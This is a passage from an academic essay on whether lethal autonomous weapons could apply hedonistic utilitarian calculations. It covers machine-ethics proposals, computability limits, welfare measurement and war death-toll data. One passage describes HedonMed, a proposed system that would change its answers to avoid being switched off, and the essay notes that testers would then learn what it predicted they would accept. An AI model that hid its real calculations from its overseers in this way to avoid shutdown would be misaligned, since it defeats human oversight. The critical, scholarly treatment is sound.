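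*Embedded ethics* (Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier, 2018) took a similar approach, using formal models of utilitarian and other ethics to evaluate each possible decision and explain the result. Lindner, Mattmueller and Nebel (2019) then extended the logic from single acts to plans. This matters to a utilitarian because the early steps of a good plan can do harm. For example, if soldiers close the road for a day to build a barrier, the closure alone only annoys drivers, but the whole plan may prevent an attack. A program that vetoed every harmful step would never build the barrier. Evaluating the whole plan avoids this problem, but it also allows a program to accept an early killing for the sake of a benefit that never arrives.

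Researchers tested their proposals on moral dilemmas from the literature. This is a sensible way to check whether a program represents a principle correctly, but it can't show whether the program would work in other situations, because whoever writes a dilemma has already decided which acts and consequences matter.

### Consequences without a stopping point

In 2000 Allen, Varner and Zinser argued that a machine could not carry out the utilitarian calculation. As Cloos paraphrases them, nobody can calculate all the consequences of every action for everyone affected, for all time. Allen, Wallach and Smit repeat the objection in *Why Machine Ethics?* (2006) and trace it to the "essentially limitless consequences of any action".

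One difficulty is the number of possible futures. If a robot has three acts at each step and each can turn out in two ways, there are six branches after one step and more than 60 million after ten. The other difficulty is that the future has no natural end, so a faster computer only moves the point at which the calculation has to stop. Winfield's simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so every half second it could simulate 30 acts for 10 seconds each. Looking a minute ahead would have cut that to five acts. Simulating one year after a single act would take more than fourteen hours.

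Allen and colleagues saw that the objection also applies to people, and asked how a moral theory can guide human beings if a computer cannot follow it. Cloos replies that most utilitarians use the theory only as a criterion of rightness, a standard for judging acts rather than a procedure for choosing them. The robot's designer still needs a decision procedure, and the theory no longer guarantees that the procedure's results will be right.

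The usual procedure is a bounded search, in which the machine predicts consequences up to a fixed time ahead and ignores later ones. This is harmless when the ignored consequences are the same for every act. The bomber's death does not affect the firing threshold, for example, because the bomber dies whether or not the robot fires. Ignoring later effects is also reasonable when nobody has grounds to expect them to favour one act over another. But if firing kills a family, reprisals are predictable, and a search that stops after ten seconds omits them.

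A short horizon can also make a machine wait too long, a problem chess programmers call the horizon effect. Suppose the car is 15 seconds away and the weapon predicts only 10 seconds ahead. Within that time, doing nothing leads to no deaths, while firing leads to 1.90 expected deaths at $p = 0.7$, so the weapon waits. Five seconds later it can predict the explosion, but by then the car may be too close to disable safely.

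Planners like Utilibot's can avoid a sharp cut-off by using the discount $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, a harm 500 steps away gets less than 1% of its full weight, and an endless series of bounded rewards still has a finite total. But the modern definition of utilitarianism rules out giving less weight to delayed harm, as both this discount and Bentham's propinquity do. Tolmeijer and colleagues also warn that when designers use approximations to get an answer in time, someone has to check that the answers are still correct.

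### Settling for good enough

Lucas and Comstock, in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, propose that a machine should *satisfice*, or accept an act that is good enough instead of searching for the best. They call an act good enough if it makes some people happier and causes nobody any unhappiness. They also take into account the effort of gathering information and calculating. They imagine a medical agent called HedonMed, which would require technology that did not exist when they wrote. If it lacks the time or information to finish its calculation, it uses ordinary moral rules that have generally worked well, then replaces that answer once it can finish.

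Under this definition, the weapon at the checkpoint would disable the car at any value of $p$. Disabling the car is good enough because, compared with doing nothing, it makes nobody worse off and gives the soldiers a better chance of survival. Firing is not good enough, because it may kill the family. When $p$ is 0.9, however, disabling the car leads to 68 more deaths per hundred cars than firing would, and an act utilitarian who maximises welfare would object.

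Lucas and Comstock do not keep to this standard. In one of their examples, a medicine could either relieve Paul's small, tolerable pain or save Peter's life. They say a doctor who follows their theory would give it to Peter without hesitation, although this leaves Paul worse off than if he had received it. They also conclude that a machine's sole duty is "to produce the greatest good", which is maximising again. A version of satisficing that allowed such trade-offs would need a threshold for how much net welfare is enough, and they don't supply one.

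Satisficing also does little to answer the computational objection. The machine can stop at the first acceptable act instead of comparing all of them. But to know that the act makes nobody unhappy, it still has to trace the consequences for everyone, and satisficing sets no limit on how far it must trace them. The fallback rules answer more of the objection. A weapon could use "do not shoot unless you are certain" whenever time runs out. It would then be following a rule instead of calculating consequences in most of the cases that matter, because replacing the rule's answer later does not help someone the weapon has already shot.

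HedonMed has another feature that would be dangerous in a weapon. If it calculates an answer so inhumane that its users would switch it off, its decision rule requires it to give a different one. A team that tested such a weapon by questioning it might learn which answers it predicted they would accept, not what it had calculated.

### A theorem about checking software

In *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics* (2014), Englert, Siebert and Ziegler describe a deterministic case in which one of two acts is clearly better and all the relevant information is available, yet no computer program can always find the better act.

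An engineer who may be disloyal delivers the control software for a railway switch, along with its source code. A robot must decide whether to release her. It should keep her in custody if the software could ever send a train onto a track where people are working, and release her otherwise. To decide correctly every time, the robot needs a method that can determine, for any program, whether some input would make the program execute the instruction that sends the train onto that track.

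No such method exists, because it would solve the *halting problem*, the task of determining whether a given program will eventually finish on a given input. Alan Turing's work in 1936 led to the proof that no algorithm can do this for every program. Suppose a perfect checker existed. A programmer could use it to write a program that takes another program's code, runs the checker to find out whether that program would finish when given its own code, and then does the opposite. Given its own code, this new program finishes if the checker outputs "runs forever" and runs forever if the checker outputs "finishes", so the checker is wrong either way.

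For any program $B$ and input $y$, an engineer could write railway switch software that reads a signal of length $n$ and runs $B$ on $y$ for $n$ steps. If $B$ finishes in that time, the software diverts the train onto the workers' track. Otherwise it stops harmlessly. Some signal will therefore trigger the diversion exactly when $B$ eventually finishes on $y$, so a robot that could always tell safe switch software from deadly software could solve the halting problem. Restricting the engineer to fast software doesn't help, because this software needs only time proportional to the length of its signal.

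Englert and colleagues also give a military version, in which terrorists have tampered with the software of self-driving vehicles and army drones land on suspicious ones to check the code. A drone must use deadly force if and only if the program is malicious. By the same proof, any drone will sometimes decide wrongly or never decide.

The proof is sound, but it shows little about how often a real weapon would fail. It concerns a method that has to work on every possible program, and a drone might still correctly judge almost all the programs it meets. Englert and colleagues concede that the hard cases may be rare and artificial, and that "most" cases is hard to define when there are infinitely many. They make no claim about whether people would do better. The theorem also isn't specific to utilitarianism, because a drone that follows a legal rule to attack only malicious vehicles has the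 same problem as one that adds up welfare.

A machine can use expected welfare to decide how to act without solving the problem. It can estimate the probability that the code is malicious and compare this with a firing threshold, as the checkpoint weapon does. It will sometimes misjudge the code, but its act can still be right if rightness depends on foreseeable consequences. The theorem rules out only a guarantee that the machine will always find the act with the best actual consequences.

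In one of the paper's simpler cases, which is closer to ordinary combat, a guard shoots a villain who is pulling a railway switch to send a train towards some workers. The guard does not know that the switch has rusted solid, so the shot saves nobody. The checkpoint weapon also lacks information it needs, because it cannot see who is in the car. This kind of failure can be explained without mathematics, and better sensors could reduce it.

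The software problem also has a partial remedy. Englert and colleagues recommend that manufacturers supply a machine-checkable proof that the software meets its specification. Checking a supplied proof is much easier than analysing an arbitrary program, and an authority can reject any software without one. The proof covers only what is in the specification, so it would not catch a badly chosen value for a human life. Englert and colleagues oppose developing lethal autonomous weapons, and they worry that a government could use their theorem to excuse an unlawful killing as a provably unavoidable error.

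### Values that nobody wrote down

In all these systems, a person chose the values, but a machine can also learn them from examples. Tolmeijer and colleagues warn that a machine trained this way may learn the wrong rules, or fail in cases unlike its training data. Developers train large language models mainly on text and may never set a value for a life, so researchers have to infer one from the models' choices.

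Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave language models many pairs of outcomes, asked which of the two each model preferred, and fitted a utility to every outcome. In their statistical model, the utility of outcome $x$ varies around a mean $\mu_x$ with variance $\sigma_x^2$, and the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

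where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model nearly always chooses $x$, the fitted mean for $x$ ends up well above the mean for $y$. By varying the number of people in each outcome, the researchers could estimate how many lives in one country the model would trade for a life in another. For GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in 2024, the estimate was roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

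A ratio like that would change when a weapon fires. If the checkpoint weapon gave each family member ten times the weight of a soldier, its firing threshold would rise from 0.77 to 0.97. If the weights were reversed, the threshold would fall to 0.25, and the weapon would fire on cars that probably held families. An inspector could find such weights in the code if a programmer had written them into the formula, but would have to run an experiment to detect learned weights, which are spread through the model.

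However, there are good reasons to doubt that the ratio reflects a settled value. The models had to pick one of two outcomes and could not rate them as equally good. A model with no real preference between two lives might still consistently pick one, perhaps because of a detail of wording, and this would appear as a preference in the fitted utilities. The models also chose between short written descriptions with nothing at stake, and they may choose differently when they control equipment. Newer models may have quite different ratios.

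The researchers fitted utility to the logarithm of the number of people, so going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. Hedonistic act utilitarianism counts the hundredth death as much as the first if the loss of pleasure is the same. A weapon that used the fitted curve would therefore give too little weight to each additional victim of a large attack, even if it treated every nationality alike.

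## How bad is a death or an injury on a hedonistic scale?

In the checkpoint arithmetic, we counted every death as the same loss to keep the sums short, but hedonism doesn't support that assumption. If only pleasure and pain matter, how bad a death is depends on how the person's life would have gone, and a robot that follows the theory has to estimate this for everyone it might kill.

### What a death takes away

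The Greek philosopher Epicurus, a hedonist, concluded that death is nothing to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his argument. Only experiences are good or bad in themselves, and being dead is not an experience. Something that isn't bad in itself can still be bad because of what it makes us feel, but the dead feel nothing. So being dead is not bad for the person who dies. A weapon built on this argument would count only the pain of dying and the effects on survivors, so it would assign zero harm to an instant death that affected no one else.

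Thomas Nagel pointed out in 1970 that an event can also be good or bad for us because of what it prevents. An anaesthetic is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, even if it gives him no pleasure. Being unconscious is bad for someone who misses a party she would have enjoyed, even if it causes her no pain. On the *deprivation account*, death is bad because it prevents pleasure that the person would otherwise have had. Wareham argues in *Deprivation and the See-saw of Death* that this account answers Epicurus even if pleasure and pain are all that matter, so a hedonist can accept it.

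For a person $i$ killed at time $t$, the loss is

$$L_i = \int_t^{T_i} u_i(s)\,ds,$$

where $u_i(s)$ is pleasure minus pain at moment $s$, and $T_i$ is when the person would otherwise have died. A painless killing costs the victim this and nothing more.

The loss from a death can be negative. The encyclopedia gives the example of Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Her death is bad for her if she would otherwise have had 25 more good years and then five bad ones, but good for her if she would have had 25 bad years and then five better ones. In the second case, a machine using the formula would score killing her as a benefit, before counting the effects on anyone else.

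$T_i$ is awkward to use in a war, because a person who survives one attack might die the next week anyway. A machine that used peacetime life tables would overestimate what people under bombardment stand to lose by being killed. If it corrected for the bombardment, it would count the deaths of people in the most dangerous streets as the least bad.

Philosophers also argue about *when* death is bad for someone, since she no longer exists to be badly off. A machine doesn't have to settle this, because it only needs to subtract her lifetime total if she dies from her lifetime total if she survives. The first total can be lower even if there is no moment at which she is worse off.

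The pain of dying adds little to how bad a death is. Suppose ordinary life averages +1 and a man bleeds to death for ten minutes at −10. His agony cancels out 100 minutes of ordinary life, while the death itself may deprive him of fifty years. Even at −10,000, the agony would cancel out only about ten weeks. But a hedonist can't assume that wounding people is less bad than killing them, because an injury can last for decades. A wound that lowers someone's average from +1 to 0 for forty years is as bad as a death that removes forty years at +1, and a wound that lowers it to −1 is twice as bad.

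Other people's grief counts too, but it may not affect the decision. If every death at the checkpoint causes grief worth a tenth of a life, the four civilian deaths count as 4.4 and the six soldiers' deaths as 6.6, and the firing threshold stays at 0.77. The threshold changes only if some deaths cause more grief than others, which can happen when a whole family dies together, because the people who would have grieved most are also dead. If each soldier's death caused twice as much grief as each family member's, the threshold would fall to 0.75.

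Fear can add up quickly. If 10,000 townspeople each lost one day's pleasure after hearing about the shooting, they would lose about 27 years of pleasure in total. The same shot therefore does less harm on this scale if the army can keep it secret.

### Comparing one person's pleasure with another's

To add these losses together, the machine needs a common unit, and the economist Lionel Robbins doubted that science could provide one. Robbins (1932) was attacking the argument that moving money from rich to poor must increase total satisfaction. If two people disagree about which of two goods A prefers, he wrote, they can ask A or watch what he does. If they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from his income than B gets from a larger one, they have no way to test it, because even a blood test would measure only blood, not satisfaction. If a member of some caste claimed to get ten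 times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of an "inferior" caste, we could call the claim hateful but could not show that it was wrong.

At the checkpoint, accepting such a claim on behalf of the soldiers would give them the ten-to-one weighting that lowers the threshold to 0.25. Robbins was willing to assume equal capacities because the assumption is convenient and he thought societies that rejected it were unstable, but he objected to presenting it as a scientific finding.

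Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, starts from a concert ticket that he can't use. He would give it to the friend who would enjoy it most, so he has to compare his friends' enjoyment, and people make such comparisons all the time. He explains them with a function,

$$U_i = V(A_i, R_i),$$

where $A_i$ is person $i$'s situation, $R_i$ describes the effects of that person's genes, education and experience, and $V$ contains the psychological laws that everyone shares. We know $V$ poorly, so we make mistakes, especially about people from very different cultures. But a comparison can be mistaken without being meaningless.

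This is a good reply to the charge of meaninglessness, though Robbins could ask how anyone would check that $V$ is the same for everyone. Harsanyi thought sceptics had exaggerated the difficulty of comparing people's ordinary pleasures and calamities, and a shattered knee is surely an ordinary calamity. He was less sure about admirers of an abstract art form he did not enjoy, who might be deceiving themselves about how much they enjoyed it. A foreign army judging the lives of local drivers is in the position where he expected the most error. Its engineers will probably understand their own soldiers better than the people in the cars, so the errors may not cancel out.

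Harsanyi adds that a utilitarian has to compare only differences in welfare, and doesn't need everyone's scale to start from the same zero. That is enough for handing out a ticket, but when the choice is whether to kill someone, the difference is between the rest of a life and no experience at all, so its size depends on how far above neutral that life would be. He also treats maximising total welfare and maximising average welfare as equivalent for most purposes, because the number of people is usually constant, but killing someone changes it. If the average covers only those still alive afterwards, killing anyone less happy than average raises it. Killing someone raises the total only if the rest of their life would have been worse than nothing.

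### Adding up moments of experience

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, discuss both how to find the neutral point and how to add experiences over time. They compare pleasure with temperature. If someone puts one hand in each of two pails of warm water, one warmer than the other, both hands eventually have the same neutral feeling, neither hot nor cold, despite the difference in temperature. They think the point between pleasant and unpleasant can serve as a natural zero in the same way, and can support comparisons between people.

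Their theory begins with the pleasure or pain of a single moment. It then makes three assumptions: adding a neutral period does not change the total; improving a moment never lowers the total; and replacing one part of an experience with a better part improves the whole. These hold if and only if the total ranks experiences by

$$\int v(u(s))\,ds,$$

where $v$ never decreases and $v(0)=0$. The function $v$ is needed when people can say only which of two moments is worse. If their ratings also show by how much, $v$ drops out and the total is the plain sum over time that $L_i$ uses. The order of the moments makes no difference, and neither does the date, so this theory has no place for Bentham's propinquity.

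People do not follow this rule when they judge past pain. In one experiment, 32 people held a hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Among colonoscopy patients who reported their pain every minute, overall ratings afterwards correlated at 0.67 with the average of the pain at the worst moment and at the end, but at only 0.03 with the procedure's length.

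A hospital that asks wounded people how bad their recovery was might get similar answers whether it took six weeks or six months. Kahneman and colleagues suggest asking separately how long an episode lasted and how bad it was on average, which would help. They warn that their experiments covered only short episodes that people underwent passively, with no mixture of pleasure and pain. They also expect a single scale to fail when it is used to compare radically different situations, such as a person's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

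Life in wartime mixes long periods of mild pleasure with short periods of intense suffering, a mixture they did not study. Suppose a woman in a besieged town spends fourteen hours a day at +1 and two hours under shelling. Her day totals +2 if the shelling rates −6, and −2 if it rates −8. Nobody could reliably tell those two ratings apart, but at −8 a machine that projected the same total for every future day would count her death as a gain.

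### Life-years, disability weights and survey scores

A designer would therefore have to use figures that someone already collects. Life-years are the simplest. Suppose the parents in the car have 45 years left each and the two children 65 each, which makes 220, while six soldiers with 50 years each have 300. The threshold becomes

$$\frac{220}{220 + 0.2 \times 300} \approx 0.79.$$

That is close to the 0.77 from counting deaths, because the family members have only slightly more time left on average than the soldiers. The two methods disagree only over a narrow range of $p$. At $p = 0.78$, for example, counting deaths favours firing and counting years favours disabling the car. The gap is much larger with different passengers. If the car might hold four grandparents with ten years left each, the threshold is 0.40, so the weapon would fire at about half the probability it needs when the car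 might hold a young family. Counting life-years also leaves out how pleasant or painful those years would be, which is what matters to a hedonist.

Disability weights partly fill this gap. A weight of 0 means full health and 1 means a state as bad as death, so forty years with an injury weighted 0.2 count as eight lost years. The machine can then compare injuries with deaths. If the disabling shots made the family's car crash, and each person's injuries were as bad as losing five years of life, the threshold would drop from 0.79 back to 0.77.

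The weights usually come from asking people to compare descriptions of health, and many of these people have never lived with the conditions described and may not know how far people adapt to them. The weights also leave out grief, humiliation and fear, except where these become illnesses. If the machine reduced each remaining year by the weight of an existing condition, four passengers with a condition weighted 0.2 would have 176 years to lose instead of 220, and the threshold would fall to 0.75, so the machine could shoot at disabled people on less evidence.

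Surveys of life satisfaction ask people to rate their own lives, often from 0 to 10, and can pick up things that health statistics miss. But 0 is only the lowest answer on the form, and may not be the point where pleasure and pain balance. Suppose the family would rate their lives at 4 and the soldiers at 7, and the machine measures each rating from that point and multiplies it by the years left. If the point is 0, the threshold is 0.68. If it is 2, the threshold is 0.59. If it is 5, the family's remaining lives have negative value, and the weapon fires on every car, even one that is certain to contain a family.

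Wartime makes these scores harder to use. A survey can't include the dead, it easily misses people who have fled, and interviewers struggle to reach anyone under heavy fire. Respondents may rate their lives relative to last month's shelling, so their scores can stay steady while their welfare changes. A regional average is also a poor guide to the welfare of four particular people in a car.

### Do attackers and soldiers count fully?

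Act utilitarianism gives an attacker's pleasure the same weight as anyone else's. The checkpoint case has not shown this so far, because the bomber dies whatever the weapon does. Suppose instead that the soldiers capture him alive whenever the disabling shots work. Firing to kill would then cause $p + 4(1-p)$ expected deaths, and trying to disable the car would cause $0.2p \times 7$, so the threshold for firing to kill rises from 0.77 to 0.91. If there were two attackers in the car, the weapon would never fire to kill, even if their identity were certain, because killing them would cause two deaths and trying to disable the car would cause 1.6 on average.

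Under the theory, an attacker's survival can still count as dangerous, since he may kill later. But that danger consists of losses to other people, and it mostly disappears once he is locked up.

Many philosophers of war hold instead that a person who is responsible for a wrongful threat makes himself *liable* to be killed, meaning that killing him to stop it does not wrong him. Giving the bomber's pleasure a weight of zero would bring the threshold back to 0.77, but it would represent liability poorly, because liability concerns what he may complain of rather than how much his pleasure counts. With a weight of zero, the machine would have no reason to capture him instead of killing him when capture is just as safe for everyone else, whereas most people who believe in liability still object to unnecessary killing.

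The soldiers may be liable as well, if they are serving an army that had no right to be there. Someone might also give their lives less weight because they accepted risks that the family did not. Giving each soldier's life half weight has the same effect as counting each civilian twice, so the threshold is again 0.87. An act utilitarian has to reject both reasons, but could get a similar threshold of 0.88 by counting life-years, if the posting were so dangerous that the soldiers could expect only 25 more years each.

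### When misery makes killing cheaper

Suppose the machine predicts that the family's lives will be miserable and gives each family member half weight. This has the same effect as counting each soldier twice, so the threshold falls to 0.63 and the weapon shoots to kill at $p = 0.7$, although disabling the car would save more lives.

Hedonistic utilitarianism counts a death as less bad when the victim could expect less pleasure, because it treats equal amounts of pleasure equally and such a person has less to lose. A bonus for the army's own side has no such basis in the theory. The adjustment for expected pleasure still troubles many hedonists. If an army destroys a town's water supply and makes its residents miserable, shooting them then counts as less bad. Poverty, chronic pain and depression would have the same effect.

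Hedonists can dispute the estimate. Outsiders may underestimate how much pleasure people find in hard conditions, and a war that makes a family miserable this year may end next year, with sixty years of the children's lives still to come. Hedonists can also reply that the best response to misery is to relieve it, although a weapon at a checkpoint can't do that. Or they can tell the programmer to count all lives equally because estimates of other people's happiness are too unreliable and too easy to bias. That policy seems sensible to me, but the implication remains, because a machine with accurate estimates would still have to use them.

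On a preference-based account, the machine would count a thwarted desire as bad for someone whether or not she ever feels it. A mother who badly wants to see her children grow up would therefore lose a great deal by dying, even if her days are mostly unpleasant. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, notes that hedonism leaves a lot of freedom in deciding how much suffering an experience contains, while a preference utilitarian should generally respect what people show they want. If people say they are glad to be alive, he would usually assume that their lives are above zero, at least at that moment. A machine that took the family's wish to live at face value would have no reason to halve the weight it gives them.

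A preference account would have other problems. The bomber's preferences would count too, including the preference that the soldiers die. Tomasik imagines a world with only two beings, one who wants to build domino towers and one who wants to prevent them, and lets the stronger desire win. By that method, a fanatical bomber's desire counts for more than a half-hearted bomber's, unless the programmer adds a rule against malicious desires. A baby may have no desires about its future, so a preference account can give its death less weight than hedonism does. And some people would not give up their lives for anything. Tomasik discusses a similar case, a person who would refuse one second of torture in exchange for eternal bliss, and treats the preference as very strong but finite, so that it doesn't automatically outweigh everyone else's.

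Robbins's doubt about comparing utilities between people also applies here. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, sets out a way to infer a being's goals from its physical make-up, using Bayes' theorem in a simplified model world. The utility functions $u$ and $2u$ describe the same preferences, but if the machine records a person's preferences as $2u$ instead of $u$, that person counts twice as much in the sum. Oesterheld says that his formalism makes this problem more explicit but doesn't solve it.

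Objective-list accounts add goods such as friendship, knowledge and freedom, which a person can have while feeling wretched. Counting these goods would raise the family's weight by an amount that depends on the list. Lives could still count unequally, because a lonely or uneducated person may also score low on the list. A designer could guarantee everyone part of the score by giving a fixed value to being alive. If that fixed value made up half of a soldier's weight and happiness the other half, each miserable family member would count as 0.75 and the threshold would be 0.71, so at $p = 0.7$ the weapon would disable the car. If the fixed value made up only a third, the threshold would be 0.69 and the weapon would shoot to kill.

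## Can the effects of a strike be predicted and counted?

Even if an army settled how much weight to give each life, its weapon would still need to predict how many people a strike will kill and what later effects it will have. Engineers can test such predictions only against records of past wars, and those records disagree widely.

### Counting the dead in Iraq

Spagat (2024), in *The violent death toll from the Iraq War*, compares three well-known sources on violent deaths in Iraq from the invasion of March 2003 to the middle of 2006. He recalculated the estimate from a survey published in *The Lancet* in 2006, and added combatants to the civilian total of Iraq Body Count, a project that records individual deaths.

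| Source | Method | Violent deaths | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 *Lancet* survey | Interviews with 1,849 households in 47 clusters | 670,000 | 440,000 to 940,000 |
| Iraq Family Health Survey | Interviews with 9,345 households in 971 clusters | 151,000 | 104,000 to 223,000 |
| Iraq Body Count, with combatants | Media reports, plus records from morgues, hospitals and others | 77,000 | None, because it is not a sample |

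The bottom of the *Lancet* survey's interval is nearly twice the top of the Family Health Survey's, so chance in selecting households is a poor explanation for the gap. The number of clusters, or groups of neighbouring households, matters because one car bomb can affect several households in the same cluster. Forty neighbouring households therefore provide less information than forty scattered across the country. With only 47 clusters, a few badly hit streets can change the national figure. The *Lancet* survey recorded 24 violent deaths in one cluster in July 2006, after the intended period had ended, and these account for about 50,000 of the 670,000.

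The choice of streets may also have raised the estimate. According to *Iraq War mortality estimates*, a systematic review, the researchers picked a main street at random, then a residential street that crossed it, and started from a random household there. Critics argued that people living near main streets face more violence than most. In 2009 the American Association for Public Opinion Research censured the survey's lead researcher, Gilbert Burnham, for refusing to disclose essential facts about its methods. Spagat also cites evidence of fabricated data.

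The Family Health Survey has a different weakness, which is its reliance on two adjustments. Its teams could not safely visit some clusters, so the researchers estimated deaths there. They assumed that the missing clusters in Baghdad were about four times as violent as those they visited, which made Baghdad's share of deaths match Iraq Body Count's. They then multiplied the result by more than 1.6 to allow for deaths that households had not reported, although they warned that this correction assumes a stable population, which Iraq did not have. Without the two adjustments, the estimate is 73,000, close to Iraq Body Count's 77,000. Some adjustment was probably necessary, because an army cannot reasonably assume that areas too dangerous to visit were as safe as the others. Iraq Body Count, by contrast, can miss deaths that no journalist, hospital or morgue recorded.

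Spagat concludes that the *Lancet* figure is far too high. He has written with Iraq Body Count's founders, so he is not neutral, but a later survey supports him. Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues, including Burnham, interviewed 1,976 households in 100 clusters for *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (2013). From their data, Spagat estimates 110,000 violent deaths by mid-2006 using people's reports about their households, and 71,000 using their reports about their brothers and sisters. So two estimates from the same survey can differ by this much, depending on which relatives interviewers ask about.

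None of the surveys separates civilians from combatants, so a weapon's designers would need other data to estimate how often strikes kill the wrong people.

### The official count in Gaza

*Accounting for uncertainty in conflict mortality estimation* describes a dispute over the official death toll from Gaza's Ministry of Health. Some critics suggest that the ministry inflated the toll for political reasons, while others think it is too low because it leaves out people missing under rubble.

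Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues tested the official death toll in Gaza with a household survey (*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict*, 2026). Interviewers visited 2,000 households between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. They first asked who had been living together on 6 October 2023, the day before the war began, and then what had happened to each person. This order made respondents less likely to include dead relatives who had lived elsewhere. The researchers estimated 75,200 violent deaths, with a 95% interval of 63,600 to 86,800. The ministry had reported about 49,090, which is 35% lower.

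An earlier study by Jamaluddine and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by a different method, *capture–recapture*, which uses the overlap between lists of the dead to estimate how many deaths are missing from all of them. The fewer names two independent lists share, the more deaths are probably missing from both. The study estimated 64,260 deaths from injuries by 30 June 2024, and the ministry's figure was about 40% lower. Two of the study's three lists came from the ministry, so the household survey is a useful independent check.

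The survey has gaps too. Interviewers could not find households in which everyone had died, and they could not enter northern Gaza, Gaza City or Rafah, though they did interview people displaced from those areas. Higher death rates among the people who stayed there could raise the estimates by 7 to 27%. The main estimate also counts all of the estimated 12,200 missing people as alive. However, one team of interviewers recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths in the sample, and leaving out its data lowers the estimate to 64,100, which is still well above the official figure. Spagat and colleagues think this team recorded so many deaths because it covered badly hit places.

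The ministry's figures were more accurate about who had died than about how many. Women, children and people over 64 made up 54.0% of the deaths it reported and 56.2% of those in the survey. A machine that used official figures might therefore have roughly the right mix of victims but miss a third of the deaths.

By 16 March 2026 the official death toll had passed 72,200, according to *Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East* (2026). If that count were still 35% too low, the true number would be about 110,000, but the undercount may have changed as the ministry recovered bodies and updated its records.

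### Deaths from disease, hunger and displacement

War also causes *indirect deaths*, such as when a diabetic runs out of insulin or a baby in a crowded camp dies of diarrhoea. Researchers usually estimate these by comparing the number of non-violent deaths during the war with the number expected in peacetime. In Gaza, Spagat and colleagues estimated 16,300 non-violent deaths, compared with about 7,700 expected in peacetime. The difference is 8,540 excess deaths, with an interval of 4,540 to 12,500, or about one for every nine violent deaths.

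Estimating a war's indirect deaths from the ratio of indirect to violent deaths in another war is risky because the ratio differs between wars. Spagat and colleagues found no empirical basis for an earlier projection that indirect deaths in Gaza could be four times as numerous as violent ones. In their comparison with other wars, a record of the dead in Kosovo classified only 281 of 13,517 deaths as indirect. In Yemen, direct combat caused 67.2% of excess deaths between 2015 and 2019, so there was about one indirect death for every two in combat.

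Iraq may have had a much higher ratio of other deaths to violent ones. Rawaf (2013), in *The 2003 Iraq War and Avoidable Death Toll*, puts Hagopian and colleagues' estimate of excess deaths close to half a million. Spagat's two estimates of violent deaths through 2011, from the same survey, are 200,000 and 140,000. Subtracting these from half a million gives between 1.5 and 2.6 other deaths for every violent one. The calculation is crude because the figures come from different questions and have wide intervals, but it gives a ratio at least seventy times Kosovo's.

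Some of the variation is real. An epidemic does more harm where people were already malnourished, and less where aid workers can reach them. The ratio is also lower when more people die violently, so heavy bombing can wreck the hospitals and still produce a low ratio. The ratio can also change during a war. The Gaza survey ended months before an international panel declared famine in Gaza City in August 2025, and Spagat and colleagues think the ratio has probably risen since.

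Counting methods also account for some of the difference between death tolls. The Kosovo record lists individual victims, so it could easily miss an old man who died of pneumonia after fleeing his home. A comparison with peacetime death rates would include him without anyone having to establish why he died, but it depends on a guess about how many people would have died anyway.

At the checkpoint, a multiplier that applies equally to every death leaves the firing threshold at 0.77, just as equal grief for every death did. The threshold changes when one outcome has indirect effects that another lacks. If the bomb would break a water main and five people would then die from dirty water, a successful bombing would kill eleven people besides the bomber, and the threshold would fall to 0.65. An engineer can't learn from a national average whether there is a water main beside this checkpoint.

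### Do civilian deaths lead to more attacks?

A strike can also affect how people behave. Survivors may join an armed group, or neighbours may stop warning soldiers about bombs. *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2016) used declassified data on tips to Coalition forces in Iraq and found that tips fell after government forces accidentally killed civilians and rose after insurgents did. Soldiers who accidentally kill a family at a checkpoint could therefore receive fewer warnings about later bombings.

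Showing that strikes *cause* later violence is hard because armies tend to strike places where violence is already rising. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) avoids this problem by using records from the Vietnam War. US advisers answered 169 questions about each hamlet's security, politics and economy. A mainframe computer used Bayes' rule to turn the answers into scores from 1 to 5 on 19 topics, with higher scores for safer hamlets. It then rounded each score to a whole number and combined the rounded scores into one overall rating.

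Rounding could give two almost identical hamlets different overall ratings, because a score of 4.4999 on one topic became a 4 while a score of 4.5001 became a 5. Military planners saw only the overall rating, which was one factor they considered when allocating air strikes. In the next quarter, the share of months with bombing or artillery fire near inhabited areas was 5.4 percentage points higher for hamlets just below a cut-off than for those just above it, compared with an average share of 28%.

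Since chance largely decided which side of the cut-off a hamlet fell on, Dell and Querubin could treat the extra bombing almost like an experiment. Hamlets on the two sides had been similar before the extra bombing. In a 1969 trial, when the computer produced ratings but planners did not receive them, falling below a cut-off had no effect on bombing.

They estimate that going from no bombing to the average amount raised the chance that a local guerrilla squad was present by 27 percentage points, from an average of 38%. The political branch of the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents, became 25 points more likely to be active, and an insurgent attack became 9 points more likely. The local government became 25 points less likely to collect taxes. Effects on nearby villages were small and tended to go in the same direction, so the bombing probably did not just push insurgents from one village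 to the next.

These figures are partly extrapolated. Over the rest of the war, falling below a cut-off raised bombing by only 4.4 points, about a sixth of the average, so the actual gap in guerrilla squads between hamlets on either side was probably about 5 points. The figure of 27 holds only if the effect grows in proportion to the bombing. The method also can't measure the effect of strikes that planners would have ordered whatever the rating, such as those based on detailed intelligence about an important target. Such strikes may help the insurgents less, or at least damage them more.

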